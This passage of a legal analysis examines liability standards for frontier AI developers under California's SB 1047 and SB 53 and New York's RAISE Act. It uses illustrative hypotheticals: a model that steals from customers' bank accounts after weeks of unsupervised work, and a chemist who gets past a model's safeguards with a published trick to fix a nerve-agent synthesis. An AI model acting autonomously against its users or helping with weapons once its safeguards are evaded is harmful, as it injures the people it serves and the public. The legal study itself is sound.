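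By the draft of 5 June, the California Legislature had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. The developer now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one. A new definition added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Wiener had been under pressure from both the trade coalition, which had called the old test impossible, and the Senate Judiciary Committee, which had told him that some of the developers' obligations were "arguably overly vague". The new wording legally allowed some remaining doubt. A developer that had tested thoroughly and put the chance of a hazardous capability at 1 in 10,000 could hardly claim to have excluded the possibility, but it could plausibly give reasonable assurance. Accountants use the same phrase for the high but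 incomplete confidence that an audit provides.

Two weeks later the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) made the bill stricter. It agreed with the Chamber of Commerce that the exemption put developers in an impossible position, but it responded by abolishing the exemption and requiring every developer of a covered model to carry out a risk assessment. Under the draft, developers also had to "refrain" from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. After consulting the Merriam-Webster dictionary, the committee worried that this word required a developer only to try its best not to release the model, so it substituted the flat prohibition that survived into the final text. In the same amendments it dropped a parallel instruction to refrain from training such a model.

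This history bears on whether diligence would have been a defence to the final ban. The committee rejected a rule that a developer could arguably have satisfied by trying hard. The state's lawyers could have cited the committee's analysis to argue that a court should measure the actual risk. But the analysis would not have settled the question, because the committee changed the verb and left "unreasonable" undefined.

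The committee also narrowed an exclusion in earlier drafts for harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. It pointed out that under this exclusion, the bill might not cover a robot that stabbed many people, since its maker could have stabbed them just as easily without the robot. The new exclusion covered only publicly accessible information.

In August, Wiener changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout the bill. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin argued that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm, so the bill should use the most common standard in tort law and focus on testing and reducing risk. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. He credited the amendments to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers.

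Under the new wording, a developer had to prove that it had taken reasonable care, rather than give reasonable assurance that its model was safe. Suppose a company spends a year testing whether its model could help somebody make a pathogen, and still cannot tell because the science of such tests is too immature. It can't give reasonable assurance that the model is safe. It may well have taken reasonable care up to that point, but it would still have to consider whether a careful company would release the model without knowing.

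Under the June proposal, a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have drafted jury instructions listing five factors for judging a developer's care, such as how its protocol compared with those of its rivals. Courts could have declined to adopt the instructions. The August amendments dropped the Division and put similar factors in the statute, so courts would have had to consider them.

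Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury. The officer's certificate became a "statement of compliance" sent to the attorney general, and Calvin noted that existing law on giving false documents to public agencies still applied. Another August amendment added the words "by an ordinary person", which helps with virology papers that such a person can obtain but can't understand. Calvin explained that the words were meant to ensure that a model's expert synthesis of obscure virology papers into a bioweapon would count as a critical harm.

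### Anthropic's letters and penalties before harm

Anthropic wanted SB 1047 to provide for much less enforcement before harm occurred. On 23 July 2024 its state and local policy lead, Hank Dempsey, sent proposed changes to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. In the letter, headed "Support If Amended", Anthropic asked legislators to replace "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with a system that deterred carelessness by making companies answer for its results. It argued that because catastrophes were still hypothetical and best practices still developing, the state should hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes and let them choose their own precautions. A forum commenter, in *What’s the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, quoted this central passage and found it "particularly concerning".

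Wiener said that the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, and on penalties they clearly did. In the drafts that the two committees summarised in April and June, the attorney general could obtain an injunction, damages or a shutdown order only after harm or when there was an imminent risk. The summaries mention no such condition for civil penalties. The August text required harm or an imminent risk for penalties and removed the explicit condition on injunctions. Calvin described that removal as a simplification, because California's courts already reserve injunctions for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

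In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain of this, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. In the same letter, Anthropic (2024) called the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred much narrower than the old enforcement powers but still "a vector for overreach". It also disliked the short deadlines for reporting incidents and thought the whistleblower protections too broad. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that the company also worried that California's Government Operations Agency could set binding rules for auditors. Anthropic liked the link between a company's written protocol and its liability, which it thought would push companies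 to invest in safety research before their models became dangerous.

Anthropic had a good argument against letting officials choose the tests. In 2024 nobody knew which tests for dangerous capabilities would still be useful two years later, and a company that must run the state's tests has less time for better ones. The amendments answered this by removing the Frontier Model Division from the bill and adopting a standard of care, which leaves the choice of tests to the developer. In a separate concession, they removed penalties for breaches that caused no harm. A developer that skimped on safeguards without causing harm would then have paid no penalty unless the state could show an imminent risk, and deterrence would have depended mostly on damages.

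### Objections and replies

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, supported the bill in statements that the Senate Judiciary Committee printed in April. Hinton called its approach "very sensible" and wanted "legislation with real teeth". Bengio called it practical and a major step towards the requirements he had recommended to legislators. Both supported the bill before the August concessions, when it still contained the positive safety determination.

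Some supporters wanted SB 1047 to be tougher. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked for independent audits, arguing that companies "should not be grading their own homework". Two months later, the Assembly committee amended the bill to require outside audits. The institute also tried, unsuccessfully, to have the $500 million damage threshold removed. It argued that a developer can hardly predict in a preliminary test whether a cyberattack would cost $400 million or $600 million.

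Opponents complained most about vagueness. The Chamber of Commerce coalition called the June draft's requirements "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible". Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wrote that the bill made developers guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones" and engage in "speculative fiction" about machines running amok. The Senate committee answered the "speculative fiction" charge by pointing out that many industry leaders, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

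The committee noted that seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models internally and externally before release. Altman had told the US Senate that OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before launch. If companies were already doing this voluntarily, the committee suggested, a law requiring something similar could not be impossible to obey. This argument is fair for testing but weaker for the standard, because a company can promise to test a model and still be unable to rule out that an expert will later find a danger in it. The objection to the standard was strong against the April draft and much weaker after August, when the remaining vagueness was the kind that every negligence defendant faces, although frontier developers have less custom and case law to guide them than doctors or drivers.

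Developers who publish their models' weights objected that they would be held responsible for what strangers did with the copies. The Chamber of Commerce thought liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, since a developer "could not foresee, let alone block" every misuse. It also objected to the required shutdown capability, which seemed to make open models unlawful because a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The legislature fixed this in June by limiting the requirement to copies the developer controlled.

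Responsibility for modified copies was a harder question. Under the June proposal, the original developer stayed responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute that made a model subject to the bill. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety over that range. It cited leaked, possibly unreliable figures that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (word fragments). It also cited a statement by OpenAI that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which is roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million. Someone could therefore change a model substantially with far less compute than it took to become its developer under the bill.

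In August the legislature exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a model, but it did less for the original developer. Calvin replied that the developer had not materially enabled the harm if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. This causation argument protects the publisher of a weak model, but it would seldom protect the publisher of a strong one, because few attackers can build a frontier model from scratch. The objectors were right that SB 1047 put more legal risk on open models than on closed ones. It is less clear whether this was a defect. A developer that publishes weights knows how cheaply people can remove the safeguards, and under negligence law people are expected to act on what they know. But withholding weights deprives researchers and small companies of something useful, and the factors listed in the bill did not take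 that benefit into account.

The Chamber of Commerce also complained that the bill regulated "AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". On this view, a legislature should set rules for using AI in hospitals or power stations and leave the underlying model alone. The coalition added that model size was both too broad and too narrow a measure of risk, because a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. Wiener replied that average performance rises predictably with training compute. The largest models of the time had used about 10^25 operations and showed warning signs, so he thought it prudent to test anything ten times larger. Another reply to the Chamber is that rules about uses work for a hospital, which can lose its licence, but a person trying to make a nerve agent is not a regulated deployer of AI. The last company that can apply any safeguard to him may be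 the one that trained or released the model.

OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill created legal uncertainty, Reuters reported. The trade associations feared a patchwork of state laws and pointed to President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which already required some developers to notify the federal government about their training runs and share their safety tests. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) also objected, telling the Speaker of the California Assembly on 19 August that the latest amendments had added flexibility and clarity but that "substantial problems with the underlying construct" remained. Wiener answered that joint action by Congress and the White House looked doubtful, so California could not wait for it. The executive order proved a weak substitute for a statute, since President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

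Investors said that the bill would hurt startups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that it would hinder innovation and investment, weaken America's lead in technology and impose arbitrary obstacles on a competitive industry. Meta warned that it would make California unfavourable to AI development. Chamber of Progress predicted that the bill would entrench the largest companies, because it treated models built on those companies' models more leniently than new ones. Wiener replied that only a handful of companies spend more than $100 million on compute for one model, and that the vast majority of startups would have no new duties.

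That reply addresses the direct cost but not the effect on startups that build their products on somebody else's open model. If Meta had stopped publishing weights to avoid liability, those companies would have lost a free input even though the bill did not apply to them. How likely this was depends on how Meta would have judged its legal risk, and a warning in a lobbying letter is poor evidence of that, since the company had every reason to exaggerate. The bill did include a plan for a public computing cluster for smaller organisations, called CalCompute, which even Chamber of Progress praised. To explain the need for it, the Senate committee quoted the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had said that public research was "significantly lagging" behind industry in resources and talent.

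### Did existing law already require reasonable care?

Supporters could answer several of these objections by saying that the duty of reasonable care was not new, since section 1714(a) of the Civil Code already requires everyone, including AI companies, to use ordinary care. But that answer raises a fair question about why the state needed a bill.

Ordinary negligence law is unsettled on whether developers are liable when strangers misuse their models. The bill's words "materially enable" would have spared the state from having to argue that point. Victims could also have cited the bill in their own negligence cases, because California courts can presume negligence when a defendant has broken a safety law and caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent.

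The bill would also have produced evidence for negligence suits. A victim who sues has to find out what the developer tested, and the developer may have kept poor records. SB 1047 would have required the developer to keep its protocol and test results for as long as the model was available and for five years afterwards. The bill's audits and employee protections would have added to that record.

If a model helps someone attempt a massacre but the police stop him in time, there may be no injured person to bring a negligence claim. The attorney general could still have sued under SB 1047. The August amendments reduced this advantage over negligence law, so the final bill was closer to ordinary tort law than the drafts Hinton and Bengio had praised.

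The argument from existing law created problems for both sides. A supporter who said that the bill merely restated the law implied that it would achieve little. An opponent who called reasonable care an impossible standard had to explain how his company planned to meet it anyway, since section 1714 would remain in force after a veto. Supporters had a better argument in the more modest claim that the bill made an old duty easier to enforce where victims would struggle to enforce it themselves. Only the flat ban on release might have gone well beyond negligence, if a court had read it as depending on the actual risk.

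### What Newsom wrote

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to which models it covered (*SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

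Newsom's veto message did not mention reasonable care, negligence, unreasonable risk, damages, open models or the change from assurance to care that had occupied the legislature all summer. He came closest with the phrase "stringent standards", but in context he was objecting to where the standards applied, and he gave no opinion on whether they were too strict for a developer making a dangerous model. On enforcement he sounded much like the bill's supporters. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and called for clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

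Newsom's two complaints about coverage called for opposite changes. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a better law would cover more developers, including the startups that opponents wanted to protect. But avoiding burdens on harmless uses of large models would mean covering fewer. A threshold can be wrong in both ways at once, as the Chamber of Commerce had argued in April, but Newsom did not say which models he would have covered instead.

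The point about basic functions is also weaker than it looks. The bill required the developer to take care against critical harms before releasing a large model, but it did not require a separate safety test for every customer-service chatbot that a business built on it. The same model can answer a question about a late parcel and a question about virology, so a developer cannot examine only the risky functions.

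Newsom wanted adaptable rules that followed an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. The bill partly allowed for this by letting a state agency adjust the compute thresholds with the approval of the new Board of Frontier Models. He mentioned the board but not this power. His objection still had some merit, because the agency could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, and as computing gets cheaper a dangerous model might cost less than that.

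He rejected two of the opponents' arguments, that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in matters of national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He also noted that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills, which dealt with "specific, known risks".

The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, complained that the veto message made the bill sound more demanding than it was. He argued that most of the "safeguards and policies" amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it. That describes the bill's paperwork well but leaves out the duty of care and the ban on release, which let a court decide whether the policy was good enough. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* reported that Wiener called the veto a "setback for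 everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations".

### Lobbying and the expert group

Before Newsom gave his stated reasons in the message, opponents of the bill had tried to persuade him. Members of Congress wrote to him on 15 August to express "serious concerns". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wrote to him, citing criticism of the bill by two Democrats in Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna. Google, Meta and OpenAI had also said they opposed the bill. Newsom's spokesman, Izzy Gardon, told the Los Angeles Times in August that the governor would judge the bill "on its merits" if it reached him.

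Newsom's argument about model size closely resembles the one the Chamber of Commerce had made in April. That doesn't show that he took it from them or that their pressure decided the matter, because plenty of people without a financial interest thought compute a crude measure of danger. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold he had criticised, 10^26 operations, but replaces the test of computing cost with a test of company revenue. It has no general duty of reasonable care, a feature of SB 1047 that he had not mentioned. His objection to measuring models by size therefore cannot have been as firm as the veto message suggests. He may have disliked the liability all along, or his advisers may have changed his mind about the threshold, but the public documents don't show which.

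Newsom announced that group of advisers when he vetoed the bill. Axios reported that he was working with Li, other researchers and industry leaders. The group became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess the risks, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect reports of serious incidents.

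When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 later in 2025, it summed up the group's approach as "trust but verify". The state would let developers choose their own precautions but require them to disclose enough for others to check those precautions. SB 1047 had already contained most of the means of verification, including published protocols, yearly audits, whistleblower protection and 72-hour incident reports. It had also let a court decide that a developer's precautions were not good enough, a power that "trust but verify" does not obviously include. Anthropic contrasted the new approach with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". That phrase suits the April 2024 draft, which required developers to implement all applicable government guidance and industry best practices, but it is an odd description of the final SB 1047, which required developers only to consider such guidance. Anthropic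 itself had judged the final bill, on balance, probably worth having.

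## New York's first RAISE Act and its ban on unreasonable risk

Less than nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York's legislature passed a similar ban on dangerous releases. Both chambers approved the first RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, three days after its final amendment, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025). The sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. The party tallies in Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a supporter's reading of the bill, add up to votes of 119–22 in the Assembly and 58–1 in the Senate.

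The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) fills less than five pages and contains no general duty of reasonable care. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports that legislators removed requirements for outside audits and whistleblower protections before the vote. Bores said that New York's Labor Law already covered most of the whistleblower section.

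### What the developer had to do

The duties applied to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. Before deploying a model, it had to implement and publish a safety and security protocol, keep records of its tests, and "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The protocol had to describe "reasonable protections and procedures", so one that offered no protections would not comply.

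Apart from incident reporting, the act required almost nothing of a company before deployment. A company could train a dangerous model behind weak cybersecurity and study it for a year without breaking the act, whereas SB 1047 would have required security measures before training began. The act did cover a company's own use of an unreleased model, as SB 1047's ban did. Its definition of deployment begins with "to use a frontier model" and exempts only training, evaluation and legal compliance, although Mowshowitz takes deployment to mean giving outsiders access.

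Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage, that a developer's model caused or materially enabled in one of two ways. One was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The other was conduct by a model, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. SB 1047 had separate categories for cyberattacks and for other harms of comparable gravity, but the RAISE Act had neither. A blackout that did $2 billion of damage could therefore have counted if a model shut down the power grid on its own, but not if a hacker directed the model step by step.

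### Does the ban require fault?

Under section 1421(2), a large developer could not deploy a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, by Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists this ban under the label "Strict Liability". Gluck gives no argument for the label and may have meant only that the ban has no exceptions. But the label is defensible, because the ban mentions neither care nor knowledge, while section 1421(5) prohibits false statements only if the developer makes them "knowingly". Courts often infer that legislators deliberately left a state of mind out of one rule if they included it in another nearby. The bill also separately requires developers to implement appropriate safeguards, so a second rule about taking precautions would seem unnecessary, which suggests that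 the ban does something stricter.

The opposing argument is that the legislature wrote a negligence test into the ban by using the word "unreasonable". Releasing any powerful model creates some risk, so a court has to decide how much is too much. Courts usually do this by weighing the risk against the burden of avoiding it, as in Learned Hand's formula.

Neither argument for strict liability rules out the negligence reading. Leaving out "knowingly" shows that the state need not prove knowledge, but negligence doesn't require knowledge either. The ban would also add something to the safeguards duty under a negligence reading. A developer might install every appropriate safeguard and find that the remaining risk was still too high. It would then have met the safeguards duty, and only the ban would prohibit the release.

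The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* describes a more lenient rule, in which developers must delay a release "if evaluations show" the danger. That would come close to requiring that the developer knew of the danger, and a developer could avoid having to delay by running poor evaluations. The ban does not mention evaluation results, so a court would probably have rejected this reading.

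The difference between strict liability and negligence matters most when a developer has been careful and the model is dangerous anyway. Suppose a model passes every known test, but after several weeks of continuous unsupervised work it begins to steal from its customers' bank accounts. No test available at launch could have revealed this. A year later, researchers invent a way to examine the model's internal workings and discover the tendency before any large theft has happened. The attorney general sues over the original release.

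To illustrate what the two sides would argue about, suppose a large theft would cost $50 billion and withholding the model would have cost the developer and its customers $1 billion.

| Evidence the court uses | Chance of the theft | Expected loss | Was the release reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a competent developer could have known at launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| What the researchers found a year later | 1 in 10 | $5 billion | No |

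Both rows describe the same model and release. The developer broke the ban on launch day under strict liability, but not under the negligence reading. Under that reading, it would break the ban if it kept selling access after the researchers published their findings.

A court would need a cut-off for which of the evidence available by trial it considers. If it took account of whether the theft had happened, the chance would be either one or zero, and there would be no risk left to weigh. Many American courts, including New York's, have a cut-off for badly designed products. They assume that the manufacturer knew about the defect and consider whether a reasonable person would still have sold the product. Lawyers call this strict liability, even though it involves a reasonable person. If a court applied this test to the ban, it would assume that the developer knew what the researchers had discovered,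 so the careful developer would lose.

To apply the word "unreasonable," a court would still have to decide whether to treat the developer as having known only what it could have discovered at launch or as having known the model's true tendencies.

Even under the negligence reading, a developer could not win just by proving that no test would have found the problem. A competent developer knows that its tests miss things, so the risk at launch includes the chance that they missed something. Eden (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, argues that a controlled test cannot reproduce the harms that emerge when millions of people use a model, and that the act's testing rules might produce "compliance theater". If Eden is right, a clean test result is weak evidence of safety, and a reasonable developer would release the model to a few customers first or limit how long it could work unsupervised. The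 argument is weaker for weapons, because a small group of chemists can test whether a model corrects mistakes in a synthesis.

The court would also have had to decide what to weigh against the risk. SB 1047 listed factors for judging care, but New York's legislature listed none, so lawyers could have argued over whether to count the model's benefits to medicine or business. They could also have disputed the word "create". If three rival models with the same dangerous ability were already on sale, a developer could have argued that a fourth created little additional risk. The attorney general could have replied that every developer could make the same argument by pointing to the others' models.

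The negligence reading seems to fit the text better. The ban governs the decision to deploy, "would create" refers to what would follow from that decision, and a developer can't obey a rule that depends on facts nobody can discover. New York's legislators also left out SB 1047's instruction to construe the law liberally. But the argument for strict liability was strong enough that a cautious company would have had to plan for it. Courts will probably never settle the question, because the first RAISE Act was nominally in force for only about eight days.

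### Harm inflicted by another person

The definition of critical harm included a clause on harm by an "intervening human actor". Such harm counted as a result of the developer's activities only if it met three conditions:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing the harm about;
- the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
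- alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated that conduct.

The ban and the safeguards duty both concerned the risk of critical harm, so these three conditions limited both. The conditions resemble the elements of a negligence claim, so for misuse by other people the ban included an element of fault however a court read "unreasonable". Mowshowitz reads the definition as a robust way of saying "if you trigger this provision you screwed up". That is a fair description of the rules on misuse, but it does not fit a model that steals on its own initiative, because the conditions apply only when a human actor intervenes. The dispute about strict liability therefore matters most for that kind of harm.

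Suppose a chemist spends months trying to make a nerve agent and fails. He then uses a published trick to get past a model's safeguards, and the model finds the errors in his method. He releases the agent in a ferry terminal, killing 30 people and seriously injuring 90. The attack is serious enough to count under the bill because he used a chemical weapon and killed or seriously injured 120 people.

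The chat logs would help the state prove that the model was a substantial factor, because they show him failing before he used it and succeeding afterwards. If he had only asked the model to summarise a textbook he already owned, the developer would have had a good defence.

Foreseeability would depend partly on the developer's own publications. *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) quotes OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. A company that had published a similar warning about chemical weapons could hardly call the chemist's conduct unforeseeable. The state would find it harder to show that the conduct was "probable." If the word meant more likely than not, the developer could argue that any particular user is very unlikely to be a poisoner. The state could reply that, among hundreds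 of millions of users, somebody will probably try. Courts have often used "probable consequence" more loosely, to mean the kind of thing a sensible person would expect to happen. A court would have had good reason to do so here, since the literal meaning would exclude most weapons attacks by strangers.

Whether the last condition was met would depend on the trick the chemist used. If researchers had published it a month earlier and a rival developer had blocked it within a week, a better security measure could reasonably have prevented the attack. If the chemist had instead spread innocent-looking questions over forty accounts, and no monitoring system of the time could have connected them, the developer would have a strong argument that the attack was not a critical harm.

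The definition excludes harm from misuse that no design, security measure or protocol could have prevented, so the ban does not cover the models that most need one, those that no safeguard can make safe. The state's best answer would be that a decision to withhold a model is itself a safety protocol and, for a model with published weights, that keeping the weights private is a security measure. Both arguments are plausible, but the legislature could have avoided the problem by adding "or by not deploying the model" to the definition's list of safeguards.

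### False statements, penalties and enforcement

Section 1421(5) prohibited a large developer from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents that the act required. If a manager wrote that the company had tested for chemical risks when she knew it had cancelled the tests, the company would have broken this rule. If she had carelessly copied the sentence from last year's protocol and believed it, the company would not have broken the rule, although it might have breached its duty to implement the protocol. The act did not explain whose knowledge counted as the company's, which would have mattered if the engineers knew about the cancellation but the manager did not.

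Any violation of section 1421 could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million, or up to $30 million for a later violation. SB 1047 instead set its limits at 10% and 30% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The two bills' limits would have been equal for a model trained with $100 million of computing power, but SB 1047's would have been ten times as high for a $1 billion model.

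New York's penalties would have been easier to obtain, however, because the first RAISE Act did not require the actual harm or imminent threat that SB 1047 did. A developer could have owed a penalty for failing to publish its protocol, even if its model had never hurt anyone. The amount would have depended on the severity of the violation, so a court that adopted strict liability could still have imposed a small penalty on the careful developer of the stealing model.

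Only the attorney general could sue under the act, which created no private right of action. Besides penalties, the attorney general could seek an injunction or a declaration that the developer had broken the law. For a company earning billions of dollars from a model, an order to withdraw it would have been far more serious than a $10 million penalty. The act did not let the state recover damages for victims, but victims kept any claims they had under other laws. A developer could argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm or the violation.

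### Objections, replies and the governor's memorandum

The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, told legislative leaders that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products, IAPP reported. The Alliance predicted that companies would withhold advanced models from New York, and complained that the protocol added "layers of busy work" without clear standards for what was good enough. The foresight objection is weak for misuse, because the clause on intervening actors excluded unforeseeable conduct. It would be much stronger for harm caused by a model acting alone, if a court treated the ban as strict liability.

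Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the legislature had not defined "unreasonable risk" or given any examples, metrics or probability thresholds, and had left its meaning to the attorney general. The article also quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who called the bill "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions". The phrase was indeed undefined, but the attorney general could only bring a case, and a judge would have decided what was unreasonable. The bill gave no agency the power to write regulations. An attorney general could still have pressed companies to settle by threatening a lawsuit, and many would have preferred to do so because the phrase was so vague.

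Eden would have preferred a list of prohibited applications. A list would be clearer for a company building a single-purpose product, but it would do little for the developer of a general-purpose model. That developer does not build the model to make nerve agents, and needs to know how much care to take to prevent customers who might use it that way from doing so.

The trade group Chamber of Progress called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups", a claim Mowshowitz rejects because none of those startups would have had to do anything. Eden warns more narrowly that a startup could face the act's duties after spending $5 million on knowledge distillation, the use of a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The smaller model could have counted as a frontier model under the June text, but the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than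 $100 million on training frontier models.

Bores answered the critics by telling IAPP that the bill largely copied commitments that the companies had made to the Biden administration and at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and that "we're holding them to even less than what they promised". At Seoul, companies had promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they set themselves, but under the bill a judge could have decided that a company's threshold was too generous. Bores's reply therefore answers criticism of the duty to have a plan better than it answers criticism of the ban.

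Gounardes compared the bill to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars. The ban on unreasonable risk was closer to a rule against selling dangerous cars, because developers would have had to work out what it required, whereas a seatbelt rule specifies what to install.

In December 2025 Hochul complained, as the industry had, that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". Her memorandum referred to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models". *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reproduce passages from the memorandum, none of which mentions the ban, strict liability or "unreasonable risk". She announced an agreement on "certain clarifications", including published frameworks with standardised criteria and a new state office to receive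 incident reports.

The legislature could have fixed the vagueness by defining unreasonable risk or copying SB 1047's factors for judging care, but Hochul proposed a much larger change. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) cites people who had seen her draft as saying that it replaced the original text with wording almost identical to California's SB 53, which has no ban on release.

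## SB 53: the developer's own framework becomes the standard

SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care either. The words "due care" appear once, in the legislative findings at the start of the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In finding 1(p), the legislators wrote that they wanted more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". A court may use a finding to interpret an unclear rule, but the attorney general can't sue a developer for ignoring a finding. The binding rules require a developer to publish and report certain information, avoid misstatements, and follow its own published plan.

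### The duties

| Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers |
| Publish a transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers |
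| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | All frontier developers |
| Make no such statement about following the framework | Large frontier developers |

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a company can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary with little revenue.

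The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks from using its own models internally. The act sets neither a maximum level of danger nor a minimum level of mitigation. The basic transparency report is even less demanding, because a smaller developer need only publish such details as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company.

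### Weak and demanding frameworks

Suppose two large developers, Alder and Birch, each finish a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Alder promises in its framework that its safety team will consider chemical weapons before each release, using whatever methods it finds appropriate. Birch promises in its framework eight weeks of expert testing and written approval from two outside laboratories.

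Alder's team discusses the question for an afternoon and releases the model. Birch tests for seven weeks, gets approval from one laboratory, installs strong safeguards and releases its model too. Only Birch has broken the law, because Alder complied with its own framework and Birch did not. Under SB 1047, a court would have compared both companies with a reasonable developer, and Alder's conduct would have been much harder to defend than Birch's.

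Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 lets a company announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. Legislative staff came close to agreeing in July 2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) said that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they dealt with catastrophic risks.

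The group's example is probably too extreme. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and section 22757.15 penalizes a failure to publish a "compliant" document. The attorney general could argue that a page announcing that the company does nothing contains no protocols and so is not a framework. But Alder's framework contains a protocol of sorts, and the state would struggle to show that it was too weak because the act sets no standard for how strong a protocol must be.

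Earlier drafts did more to prevent vagueness. The July text required the developer to describe its plan "in specific detail", and the committee wanted yearly outside audits from 2030, in which the auditor would have identified any part of the plan too unclear to check. The legislature dropped both in September, but it added the words "comply with", which state the duty to follow the framework more plainly than the earlier "implement" did. A cautious lawyer now has a strong reason to put few firm promises in a framework, since the attorney general can enforce every precise commitment.

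A developer can also change its framework. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but the act does not require the justification to be a good one. The act leaves unclear whether a change takes effect before publication. If it does, Birch could drop the outside laboratories from its framework on Monday, release its model on Tuesday and publish the change three weeks later. The attorney general could respond that Birch still had to follow the version on its website when it released the model.

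### Where the act requires fault

The penalty section, 22757.15, lists four kinds of breach: failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with the framework. It does not specify a state of mind for any of them.

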